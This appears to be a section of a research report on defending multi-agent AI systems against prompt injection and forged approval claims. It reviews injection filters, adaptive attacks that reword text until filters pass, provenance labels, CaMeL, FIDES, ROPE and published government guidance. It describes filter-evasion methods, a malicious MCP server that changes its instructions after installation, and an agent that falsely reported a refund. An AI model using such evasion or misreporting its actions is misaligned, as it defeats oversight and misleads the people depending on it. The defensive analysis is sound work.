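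### Injection filters

When P has to accept free text, its operator can put a filter in front of the model. The filter is usually a small classifier that scores each passage, and the runtime drops any passage that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

In the earlier example, 1 in 95 validly signed messages came from a hijacked S. Out of 9,500 such messages, 100 are therefore bad. Suppose a filter flags 95% of the bad messages and 1% of the honest ones:

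```
                   flagged    passed
  100 hijacked          95         5
9,400 honest            94     9,306
```

Only 5 of the 9,311 messages that pass are bad, so the share of bad messages falls from 1.05% to about 0.05%. But 94 of the 189 alarms are false, so an employee who checks them will find nothing wrong about half the time and may start to check less carefully.

Few real filters do this well. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 of them on the text that tools return to agents in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, with each filter's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs. The best filter, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. The worst caught 0.5% in AgentDojo. At its AgentDojo rate, the best filter would reduce the bad share in the example to about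 0.19%. The worst would raise the share slightly, because it would remove honest messages at a higher rate than bad ones.

Filters that did well on one test did not necessarily do well on another. The filter PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, another collection of attacks, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs had trained its filter on injections in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no attacks from the three benchmarks in that filter's training sources.

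At their default thresholds, the filters flagged from none to over 90% of harmless outputs. PIGuard gave the reply "Password updated" the highest possible attack score. It flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo, and because an agent reads several outputs during a task, these false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

### Attackers who rewrite their messages

Liu used fixed attacks and describes the detection rates as upper bounds, because a real attacker can reword a message until it passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built automated attackers that used a filter's score on each attempt to revise the text. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against filters from Protect AI, Meta and Google, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. If attackers did as well against the filter in the example, at least 90 of the 100 hijacked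 messages would pass, and the bad share would be about 0.96%.

Many of the successful messages looked like routine company procedures, so a stricter filter would also have blocked ordinary work. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attackers.

Attackers can succeed with much less information. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, told their attacker only whether each attempt had worked and allowed six rounds of revision. Against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% with PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% with another filter, DataFilter. When the agent ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%, so the agent's model matters as well as the filter. Both models are well behind the best current ones.

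PIGuard's original 0% also came with a drop in the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed. On every model, PIGuard and Protect AI's filter reduced that number by a quarter to a half. This helps explain why PIGuard did so badly in Liu's test, since it stopped the fixed attacks only at a threshold that also blocked a lot of harmless text.

The rewritten attacks worked best when the user let outside text decide what the agent should do. For example, if the user asks the agent to complete everything on an online to-do list, an attacker who can add an entry doesn't need to write anything that looks like an attack. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases where outside text decided the task, compared with 17.3% where the user specified the whole task.

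### A second model as reviewer

A language model can review a message with more context than a small classifier has. Liu gave two models the user's request and a tool's output, and asked them whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false alarm rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the two agent environments, fewer than the best filters caught. These were small, older models, and a larger one would probably do better.

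A reviewer has to read the attacker's text, so the text may mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. In a defence called DRIFT, a model judges whether an agent's unplanned actions fit the user's request. In the *AutoDojo* tests, rewriting the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini.

A reviewer may be more reliable when it has a narrow job. Safin and colleagues added a step that deletes claims of prior approval. Although it used the same model as their Validator, it removed the forged claim in 97.2% of the attacked trials and deleted nothing from clean documents. They regard the step as a way to keep legitimate tasks moving, and rely on the checks at the tool for security.

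### Labelling information by its sources

P's runtime can also track where a message's content came from, without judging what it says. In information-flow control, a long-established security technique, the runtime attaches a label to each piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. If higher numbers mean more trust, and a model produces output *y* from inputs *x₁* to *xₙ*, then

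```
trust(y) = min( trust(x₁), trust(x₂), …, trust(xₙ) )
```

*APPA* (2026) uses this minimum in its formal rules. It means that an output is no more trusted than its least trusted input.

Suppose S writes a summary from the operator's instructions, the shop's order record and a customer's email. The first two have a trust level of 1 and the email has 0, so the summary gets the lowest level, 0. S's signature doesn't raise the level, because the customer's words are no more reliable after S has repeated them. P may read the summary, but the shop's policy can prevent P from relying on it to pay a refund.

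*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a signed advertisement. The signature is valid, but the user never asked the agent to follow the advertisement.

The runtime has to set the label because the model has already read the text. If S's model labelled its own summaries, an attacker could email it an instruction to write "trusted", just as they could email it an instruction to report an approval. ROPE's software labels a text only by the tool that returned it and the sender the platform recorded, without reading the text itself. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model's explanation may help to justify a label but can't remove one. *SPA* (2026) applies the rule even to an isolated model that has no tools. The model's output inherits the labels of everything it read, so an attacker can't use the model to turn hostile text into trusted text.

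This rule is cautious, since S may have ignored the email and used only the order record. But it is hard to tell which inputs affected a model's output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where parts of an input reappear in the output, from implicit influence, where the input affects a decision without appearing in the result. An email could lead S to write a refund request that contains none of the email's words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem, and concludes that for now the output must carry the labels of all the inputs.

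### CaMeL and FIDES

Under the minimum rule, one customer's email makes everything S writes afterwards untrusted. Researchers call this label creep, and it can stop an agent from doing much useful work. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce the problem. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that plans the work. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, turns the user's request into a program and records the source of each value the program uses.

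FIDES comes from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft. For a refund, it could work like this:

1. S's planning model asks to read the customer's email. The runtime stores the text under a name such as "email_1", labels it untrusted and shows the model only the name.
2. The planning model has a second model check whether email_1 reports damaged goods. The second model has no tools and can only answer yes or no.
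3. The planning model reads the answer and decides whether to request a refund.
4. Before the request goes out, ordinary software checks the labels against the shop's policy. The policy might allow a request that depends on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but refuse one that depends on untrusted free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without restricting the second model's answers in this way. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With label checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

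The label checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. On average across the benchmark's four areas, the ordinary agent completed 84% of clean tasks without the checks and 42% with them. FIDES, which hides untrusted text, completed 50% with the checks, so hiding the text recovered only a small part of the loss. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1.

The isolated model can still produce a false answer. Costa et al. describe an email that tells the model to write an empty summary, which the agent then sends to a colleague. The email has not changed what the agent does, but the colleague receives a useless summary. In the refund example, a customer could lie about the damage, and the second model would correctly answer "yes".

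### Choosing trusted sources for each task

A fixed rule against outside sources blocks tasks that need them. For example, a user may ask an agent to email a report to an address that appears only in a colleague's message. ROPE uses the user's request to decide which sources are acceptable:

1. Before the agent starts, a model reads the request and other trusted information. It chooses a rule for each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment. The value may have to appear in the request itself, in a message from a sender the user named, or in the user's own records.
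2. As the agent works, the runtime labels each text it reads with its origin.
3. Before a tool changes anything, ordinary software checks that each sensitive value appears in a source its rule accepts.

Authentication is useful here because it lets the runtime check whether a message really came from the colleague it names. Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks with 560 attack cases. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the agent completed 46.7% of clean tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of clean tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. The agent completed only 18.3% of clean tasks with DRIFT and none with CaMeL.

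Rewording the attacks made little difference to ROPE, because rewording doesn't change where a value came from. In the same tests, with Qwen3-235B as the agent's model, it raised the attacks' success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%. ROPE's designers ran these tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that researchers usually use fixed attacks to test defences that control an agent's actions, as they once did to test filters.

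Across both benchmarks and all models in the ROPE study, 51 fixed attacks succeeded. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which ROPE doesn't check. In another 21, the agent sent harmful text, such as a phishing link, to a legitimate recipient. In the other 7, the user had let outside text entirely determine a sensitive value.

ROPE can also block legitimate payments. When one user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, ROPE blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have written. The shop would have the same problem if a customer's email were the only source for a new bank account.

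ROPE accepts values from a named sender regardless of what that sender has read. Suppose a manager tells P to refund the amount in S's report, and S copied the amount from a hostile email. The amount appears in an authenticated message from the sender the manager named, so ROPE would accept it. To prevent this, the email's label has to reach P along with the report.

### Carrying labels between agents

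*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes an early design that gives every agent and every piece of information a trust level. An agent can read less trusted information but can't act on it until a separate verifier has approved it. The verifier's checks include whether the content is safe, so it faces some of the same difficulties as a filter. The similarly named *SafeFlow* copies labels along with messages between agents, and a label stays attached until the information meets an explicit rule for its release.

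*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) reports a small test of labels that follow a message. One agent read an untrusted instruction and passed it to a second agent. When the message went through the label-tracking software, the label followed it and blocked the second agent's critical tool call. The protection did not cover a message that the first agent paraphrased and sent by another route. Operators therefore have to route every channel between agents, including shared files and memory, through the tracking software.

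In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent returns its result in a labelled container. The agent that started it can pass the container on unopened without changing its own label. If it opens the container, its label changes to reflect what it has read, which may restrict the tools it can use afterwards.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) recommends tying labels to authentication so that the sender's verified identity stays with the message after delivery and helps determine what the receiving agent may do with it. This works well inside one company, where the same operator controls both runtimes. Between companies, the label is another claim by the sender, so an attacker who controls a marketplace's runtime could mark a hostile email as trusted. A cautious shop would treat everything from the marketplace as untrusted without a separate reason to trust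 it.

Label creep can also spread through a network of agents, because each one passes its restrictions to the next. Gregory, Domico and colleagues measured this in a simulator in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). The number of agents and the distribution of tools among them strongly affected how labels spread. Some features of the network's layout correlated closely with the loss of useful work, with rank correlations of up to 0.96 in absolute value. An operator could therefore reduce creep by, for example, giving the job of reading customers' emails to an agent that few others depend on.

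These designs are still mostly research. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found trust labels in eight academic papers but in none of the production systems it surveyed.

### The Byzantine generals

P could also ask other agents to confirm what S says. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies what agreement can achieve. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent.

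With three generals and no signatures, one traitor is enough to make this impossible. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, and lieutenant 2 says that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the commander gave two different orders or lieutenant 2 is lying, and lieutenant 1 can't tell which.

Signatures solve the problem:

1. The commander signs an order and sends it to each lieutenant.
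2. Each lieutenant checks the signature, adds another and forwards the order to the other lieutenant.
3. Each lieutenant lists the different orders that carry the commander's valid signature. A lieutenant with exactly one order on the list obeys it, and otherwise retreats.

| What happens | Orders with the commander's valid signature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A loyal commander orders both to attack | Attack | Both attack |
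| A loyal commander orders both to attack, but lieutenant 2 is a traitor and reports "retreat" | Attack, because lieutenant 2 can't forge the signature | Lieutenant 1 attacks |
| A traitorous commander signs "attack" for one and "retreat" for the other | Attack and retreat | Both retreat, and both know that the commander is a traitor |
| A loyal commander with a faulty map orders both to attack the wrong hill | Attack | Both attack the wrong hill |

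Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures let the loyal generals agree despite any number of traitors, provided that messages arrive and the generals notice missing ones and forward orders for enough rounds. Without signatures, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal. But in the last row of the table, the lieutenants satisfy both conditions and still lose the battle.

The same applies to the shop. Suppose S sends P a signed request for $120 and sends the shop's accounting agent a signed record of the same refund for $1,200. If the two agents compare messages, they will find the contradiction and can prove that S's key signed both. But if S tells both agents that a manager approved the refund, their messages will match even if no manager approved it.

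Lamport and colleagues recognised this limit in computer systems. If several processors take a reading from one faulty sensor, an agreement protocol can only ensure that they all use the same wrong value. They recommended separate sensors for important inputs.

### Shared models and shared inputs

Several reviewers can be much more accurate than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each judge 90% of refund claims correctly and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

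```
3 × 0.1² × 0.9  +  0.1³  =  0.028
```

This lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If the three agents always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

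Models from the same company tended to share more errors, so an operator might choose reviewers from different companies. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them, so two leading models from different companies are probably less independent than an operator would expect.

The rate was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Some of the gap may come from weaker models having an equal vote.

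A model's confidence may not help to identify these shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions with high confidence. The comparison used only 46 questions, so it is weak evidence by itself. All of these studies used exam questions, so the exact rates probably don't apply to refund claims.

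Shared errors also affect a model that reviews another model's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. They often overrated models from their own company even more. If the shop uses S's model to review S's reports, the reviewer is likely to miss the mistakes that S makes most often.

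Using different models doesn't help if they all rely on the same false information. Suppose a customer lies that the goods arrived broken, and S repeats the claim in its summary. Three reviewers who read only that summary won't discover the lie, even if their reasoning is perfect. The authority cut has the same weakness when one forgery deceives several signers.

The shop would learn more by giving each reviewer different evidence. One could check the courier's delivery report, another could examine the customer's photographs, and an ordinary program could search for earlier refunds on the order. Each should answer before seeing the others' conclusions, since the models in Soffer and colleagues' experiments sometimes abandoned their own answers to agree with their peers. The shop also has to consider who supplied the evidence, because if the photographs and the written complaint both came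 from the customer, two reviewers who accept them are still relying on a single source.

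## What published guidance asks for beyond identity and integrity

Most operators who connect two agents are more likely to follow advice from a government agency or an industry body than to read the research on shared errors or information-flow labels. Much of that advice covers how P can verify that S sent a message, but it varies widely on what P should check afterwards.

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published with five partner agencies has the widest scope. One of those partners, the US National Security Agency (NSA), also published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which gives advice on the protocol that connects agents to tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is an overview from an industry body for AI developers. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* is one part of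 a longer guide from a US research organisation. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues at NIST ask the public what a future project should cover.

All five are voluntary, so "required" does not appear in the table. "Asked about" means NIST raised the subject as a question but made no recommendation.

| What P needs to know | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NSA | Booth and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | RAND |
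|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: who sent the message | Advised | Advised | Asked about | Absent, but listed as an open problem | Advised |
| Integrity: whether anyone changed it | Advised | Advised | Asked about, for logs only | Absent | Advised |
| Freshness: whether it is recent and new | Advised | Advised | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Authorisation: whether the sender may cause the action | Advised | Advised | Asked about | Advised | Advised |
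| Truth of claims | Advised | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Safe content | Advised | Advised | Asked about | Advised | Absent |

Every document covers authorisation in some way, but only the six agencies advise checking whether an agent's claims are accurate. The RAND column covers one part of its guide, and other parts may address message content.

### Checks on the sender and the message

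The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, six agencies in all, give the most detailed advice on identity. They recommend separate keys for each agent, a trusted registry and mutual TLS, and they advise operators to compare the registry regularly with the agents actually running. They also want each agent to give a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. S would then have to prove that it holds its key each time it asked for a refund, not only when it first connected. The agencies also recommend signing commands and checking that nobody has altered an agent's task definition. Signed commands can provide the non-repudiation that the agencies wrongly attribute to mutual TLS.

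NSA's May 2026 advice on MCP identified more basic gaps. Authentication was optional at the time, and many developers left it out. The protocol relied on TLS to protect messages and had no integrity check of its own. NSA advises developers to include a signature, an expiry time and data for detecting replays in each sensitive message. It also warns that MCP doesn't prevent a repeated request from taking effect again. Unless the developer guards against this, a repeated refund request could be paid twice.

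RAND lists six principles taken from a software consultancy: authentication, authorisation, encryption, audit logs, data integrity and zero trust. Most of its recommendations are products that an operator could buy. Although the title calls for signed data exchange, none of them explains how one agent should sign a message to another. Its encryption list recommends mutual TLS and several message queues but does not mention the gap that leads AWS to advise signing queued messages.

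The definition of "zero trust" that RAND quotes, from the security firm CrowdStrike, requires strict identity checks on every user and device, including those inside the organisation's own network. It does not require P to doubt what S writes, so a shop could meet it by verifying S's key on every request, and P could still believe S's false sentence about the manager.

### Treating a known agent as a possible insider

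An employee who passes every identity check may still steal data, or be tricked by a phone call into sending it to the wrong person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can likewise exploit a compromised agent's legitimate access while the agent appears to work normally. The Frontier Model Forum describes agents as potential insider threats. Its definition includes unintentional harm, so it covers an S that a customer has misled as well as one that an attacker controls.

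The agencies' main answer is to require more approvals as the stakes rise. They recommend approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well when the stakes are high. The shop might let its accounting agent confirm a $120 refund, but require both that agent and a manager to approve one for $5,000. The operator has to set the boundary based on how much harm an action could do, how likely the harm is and how easily someone could reverse it. The agencies say the agent must not make this decision itself. Otherwise a hijacked S could describe a $5,000 refund as routine.

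The agencies don't say how the approving agents should differ. The shop could follow the advice by using two agents that share a model and read the same summary, but those agents would tend to make the same mistakes.

The Forum points out that human approval may create only the illusion of oversight, because people may ignore requests for confirmation or click through them. It also considers reviewing every output impractical for a person when many agents work in parallel and influence each other. It suggests that people may eventually supervise whole workflows and step in only for consequential, sensitive or uncertain actions. The agencies' tiers would fit this approach, provided the shop sets the limits so that managers see few enough requests to read them properly.

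The Forum puts more weight on fixed limits. It recommends controls outside the agent's reasoning, such as restrictions on tools and permitted actions, that no text in the agent's context can override. For riskier uses, it also describes a simple rule that operators can adopt, which prohibits any agent from having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out all at once. An attacker needs the agent to have all three to steal the data through it.

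The support agent S has all three, because it looks up customers' orders, reads their emails and replies to them. The shop could divide the work so the agent reading emails can't see other customers' orders. This would make it harder for a hostile email to extract someone else's address. But it wouldn't stop a false refund request, because S needs only the customer's email and a connection to P to pass on a false claim of approval.

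### Where to enforce the rules

In December 2025, OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list of the top ten risks for applications that use agents (OWASP, 2025). One entry, ASI07, covers insecure communication between agents. More than 100 experts contributed to the list, which OWASP describes as a starting point.

OWASP (2026) announced something closer to a mechanism in September 2026, the Agent Control Standard (ACS). According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it defines how agent platforms expose points at which an operator can enforce safety policies while an agent is running. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, explains the design. Fogel writes for Pillar Security, a company that helped to found the standard and sells products that use it. For a refund, the process could go like this:

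1. P's model proposes a call to the payment tool.
2. Before the call runs, P's runtime sends the details to a separate program, called a guardian agent. The details can include the tool, the amount and order number, P's identity and the earlier conversation.
3. The guardian permits the call, refuses it, changes it, asks for more information or approval, or defers it.
4. The runtime carries out that decision and records it in a standard format that security teams' monitoring software can read.

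The standard lets each vendor choose how its guardian makes the decision. If the guardian is a language model, S's message may mislead it too. ACS gives the shop a place to put a tool gate, but the shop still has to write the rule.

Some of the features most relevant to messages between agents are optional. Fogel describes a small mandatory core, to which an operator can add layers for tracking where data came from and for stronger signatures. According to the roadmap in a copy of the *Agent Control Standard* readme, support for refusing or changing an operation within A2A and MCP will also come in a later version. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials, also sets out where and when an operator's policies apply to an agent.

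### Checking whether claims are accurate

The agencies' advice on accuracy is spread across several lists, but together it covers much of what P would need. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that operators:

- confirm the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources;
- run redundant agents that check each other's outputs;
- require agents to show where the key parts of their answers came from;
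- record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved;
- use several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

The last of these could have caught the airline agent that reported a refund it had never made. It could also expose a false report of approval if managers record approvals in a system S can't write to. The agencies recommend running agents in environments where they can't write to logs, which would prevent S from adding a supporting record.

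One of the agencies' scenarios describes how false claims spread. A planning agent, a retrieval agent and an agent that carries out actions keep handing unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Parts of it fail, and the agents start to produce made-up outputs, which later agents accept as true. No attacker is involved yet. One agent then selects a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent. The attacker can now spread more false information because the agents trust each other's messages.

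The agencies also advise operators to watch for goal drift by comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. Suppose S's approved objective is to resolve customers' complaints under the refund policy. If an email persuades S to collect customers' card details, its objective no longer matches the baseline. But if a customer persuades S that a manager has approved a refund, S's objective is still to apply the policy. Goal monitoring could therefore catch some hijacked agents, but would probably miss an agent that pursues its approved objective based on false information.

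### Looking for hostile content

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend protecting agents from hostile text by validating and cleaning all inputs, and by using prompt injection filters with "semantic analysis", which examines a text's meaning as well as its form, to detect malicious instructions. They also want operators to check tools' responses for unsafe instructions, and to have a second agent compare each new task with the operator's policy before the first agent starts it. They say strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, which is fair because attackers have often got past filters by rewording their messages.

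NSA advises developers to treat each component's output as untrusted input to the next step. The checks should include content length, message rate, forbidden keywords, application-specific rules and signs of prompt injection. NSA adds that security software able to inspect MCP traffic is still immature and may offer only partial protection.

One of NSA's examples shows why approving a component once isn't enough. Researchers took an agent that used WhatsApp and connected it to a second server, which they had made malicious. This server supplied a harmless instruction at installation, but after its second use it switched to a malicious one, which led the agent's software to expose the user's messages. Authenticating the server again would not have revealed the change, because it was still the same server.

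NSA's general checks would let "a manager has approved this refund" through, because the sentence is short and contains no obvious keyword or instruction to P. Only application-specific rules could stop the payment, for example by requiring the manager's signature, and NSA leaves those rules to the developer.

The Frontier Model Forum says that robust security should not depend on detection alone. It recommends classifiers as a supplement to fixed controls, since fixed controls alone may restrict an agent too much. It gives CaMeL as an example of a fixed control that doesn't have to detect an attack. The Forum also warns that if false information gets into S's memory, S may keep acting on it long after the source has gone. A filter that misses one email may therefore let through a problem that lasts for months.

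Booth and colleagues put non-repudiation and prompt injection under separate headings. They ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit its effects. The separation is helpful because an operator who fully solved non-repudiation would still have to deal with prompt injection.

They also propose tracking the provenance of users' prompts and other inputs, so that an operator can consider it when deciding what an agent may do. This resembles the labels in information-flow control. If the project adopts the idea, then before deciding whether to pay a refund, P could learn that the request depended on a customer's email. The paper doesn't yet specify how the tracking would work or how one agent would pass the information to another.

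### Whether the authors say that authentication does not vouch for content

None of the five documents states directly that a message can pass every authentication check and still be false. NSA comes closest, saying that outputs should never be "implicitly trusted", even when they come from vetted components. A reader can easily infer that a valid signature isn't a reason to trust the content, but NSA puts its advice on outputs and its advice on signatures under separate headings and doesn't connect them.

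The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imply the point in several places. They warn that if agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who compromises B can affect A too, and by comparing agents to insiders they assume that a known agent can do harm. But they also overstate what mutual TLS provides. A reader might follow the advice on keys, be reassured by the claim about non-repudiation, and miss the separate lists on monitoring and output checks.

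The Frontier Model Forum says that existing identity systems assume predictable software and a single authenticated principal, whether a person or a machine. An agent that changes its behaviour after reading an email doesn't fit that assumption. The Forum treats this as an open research question and doesn't say what a receiving agent may conclude from a verified identity.

RAND's guidance is the most likely of the five to mislead on this point. It says its six principles help prevent misuse from spreading between systems and reduce exposure to poisoned or malicious tools. Authentication can keep out tools from unknown sources, but the principles help less against a hijacked S, which would pass the authentication, encryption and integrity checks and leave a complete audit log. Only the authorisation principle would limit the harm S could cause, and only if the shop made S's permissions narrow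 enough.

Technical documents with a narrower purpose can be clearer about what they don't cover. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF by an individual, specifies how agents obtain identities and prove who started them. According to its abstract, it doesn't cover agents' behaviour or their access to resources. *A2A Machine Envelope Extension v1*, an addition to A2A from the small vendor Agent Guild, defines a signed wrapper for messages and says that the wrapper "does not prove the message is true, safe, or wise". Any of the five documents could easily include that sentence next to its advice on signatures.

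### Which advice an auditor could test

Suppose the shop says it follows all this guidance and an auditor wants to check. The auditor can give a clear pass or fail on some of the recommendations, but has to decide what would count as following the others.

| Recommendation | Source | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any key that is not in the registry | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Send a request signed with an unlisted key and see whether P rejects it |
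| Give messages an expiry time and protect them against replay | NSA | Send yesterday's request again |
| Hold requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Ask an agent to delete a log |
| Prohibit an agent from combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication | Frontier Model Forum | List what the agent can read and where it can send information |
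| Use prompt injection filters | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Whether a filter is running, but not how many attacks it has to catch |
| Confirm critical facts against multiple sources | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Very little until the shop defines "critical" and decides which sources count as separate |
| Compare objectives with an approved baseline | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Whether a comparison takes place, but not how large a difference should stop the agent |

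Identity and freshness checks are easy to test because the attacker's success is exactly defined. The recommendations about content mostly name a kind of tool or activity without saying what it should achieve. For example, a shop could follow the agencies' advice to use a filter by installing the worst one in Liu's tests, which missed nearly every injection in one environment.

Content checks can be precise, though. The rule about deleting logs depends on what a request would do, regardless of who sent it, and anyone can test it in a minute. The refund gate's rule about managers' signatures is just as easy to test.

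The shop could also test the whole system by its results. An auditor might prepare 300 refund requests in which S falsely reports an approval, send them with S's real key and count how many P pays. If P pays none and the requests fairly represent the attacks that matter to the shop, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The auditor should also include honest requests, because a system that refused everything would otherwise pass. This test gives little evidence about new kinds of attack, so the shop would need to repeat it and let the testers adapt their attacks to the defences.

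None of the five documents sets a target of this kind. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend adversarial testing, including tests in which researchers attack several agents at once, and regular checks of whether agents can get around their safeguards. But they don't suggest planting false claims in authenticated messages or say what result would be good enough.

### Why broad guidance leaves methods open

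The agencies have good reasons to avoid exact methods, because a single rule about evidence would be too strict for some readers and useless to others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, who use agents for very different work. The shop can check a refund against a database, while a power company may need a second sensor, and a research team may have no record to check.

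Methods also change quickly. If the agencies had named a filter, attackers could have started studying it the next day, while the agencies might have taken a year to revise their advice. If they had set a fixed detection rate, a vendor could have met it by training its filter on the chosen test, without getting better at stopping real attacks.

The agencies say that existing evaluations may give different results after small changes in wording and may only partly reflect real conditions, which can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark. Setting a pass mark before a reliable test exists could give operators false confidence. The agencies instead advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expanding their use gradually.

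This defence is convincing for methods and exact thresholds. It is weaker for the missing statement about what authentication proves, because that statement doesn't depend on the industry or on next year's technology. A valid signature doesn't show that a manager approved a refund, for the same reason it doesn't show that a valve is closed. The statement would take one sentence and would help operators understand why the later lists matter.

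The agencies could also ask each operator to set its own standard without contradicting the defence. They could advise the shop to decide which claims can trigger a payment, name an acceptable source for each one, and record how often planted false claims get through. An auditor could then test whether the shop had kept to the sources and limits it chose. A power company could follow the same advice with different evidence.

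### NIST's unfinished work

NIST already has a format, the overlay, that could combine general advice with testable details. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls, change them to suit the system's risks, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, an overlay for agents could require P to reject messages older than a stated age, or require a named source for every claim that can trigger a payment.

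NIST plans an overlay for systems of several agents but has not released a draft. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists it as one of five proposed uses, along with a separate overlay for single agents. NIST published a concept paper for the series in August 2025 and an annotated outline of one overlay in January 2026. That outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications, not agents. In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's title because an executive order had told federal agencies to use that term.

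The identity project is also at an early stage. According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for the project, has released a summary of the comments on the concept paper and now accepts further comments continuously, but it has not yet published a draft project description. Meanwhile, NIST staff have started a series of blog posts. Fisher (2026) argued for giving agents a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future* in August, and Booth (2026) followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October.

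The series covers identity, authentication and authorisation, where NIST can build on existing standards. Fewer standards exist for prompt injection and data provenance, which the concept paper lists only as possible subjects. If the project description leaves them out, an operator could follow NIST's eventual advice on agent identity and still have no guidance on whether P should believe S.
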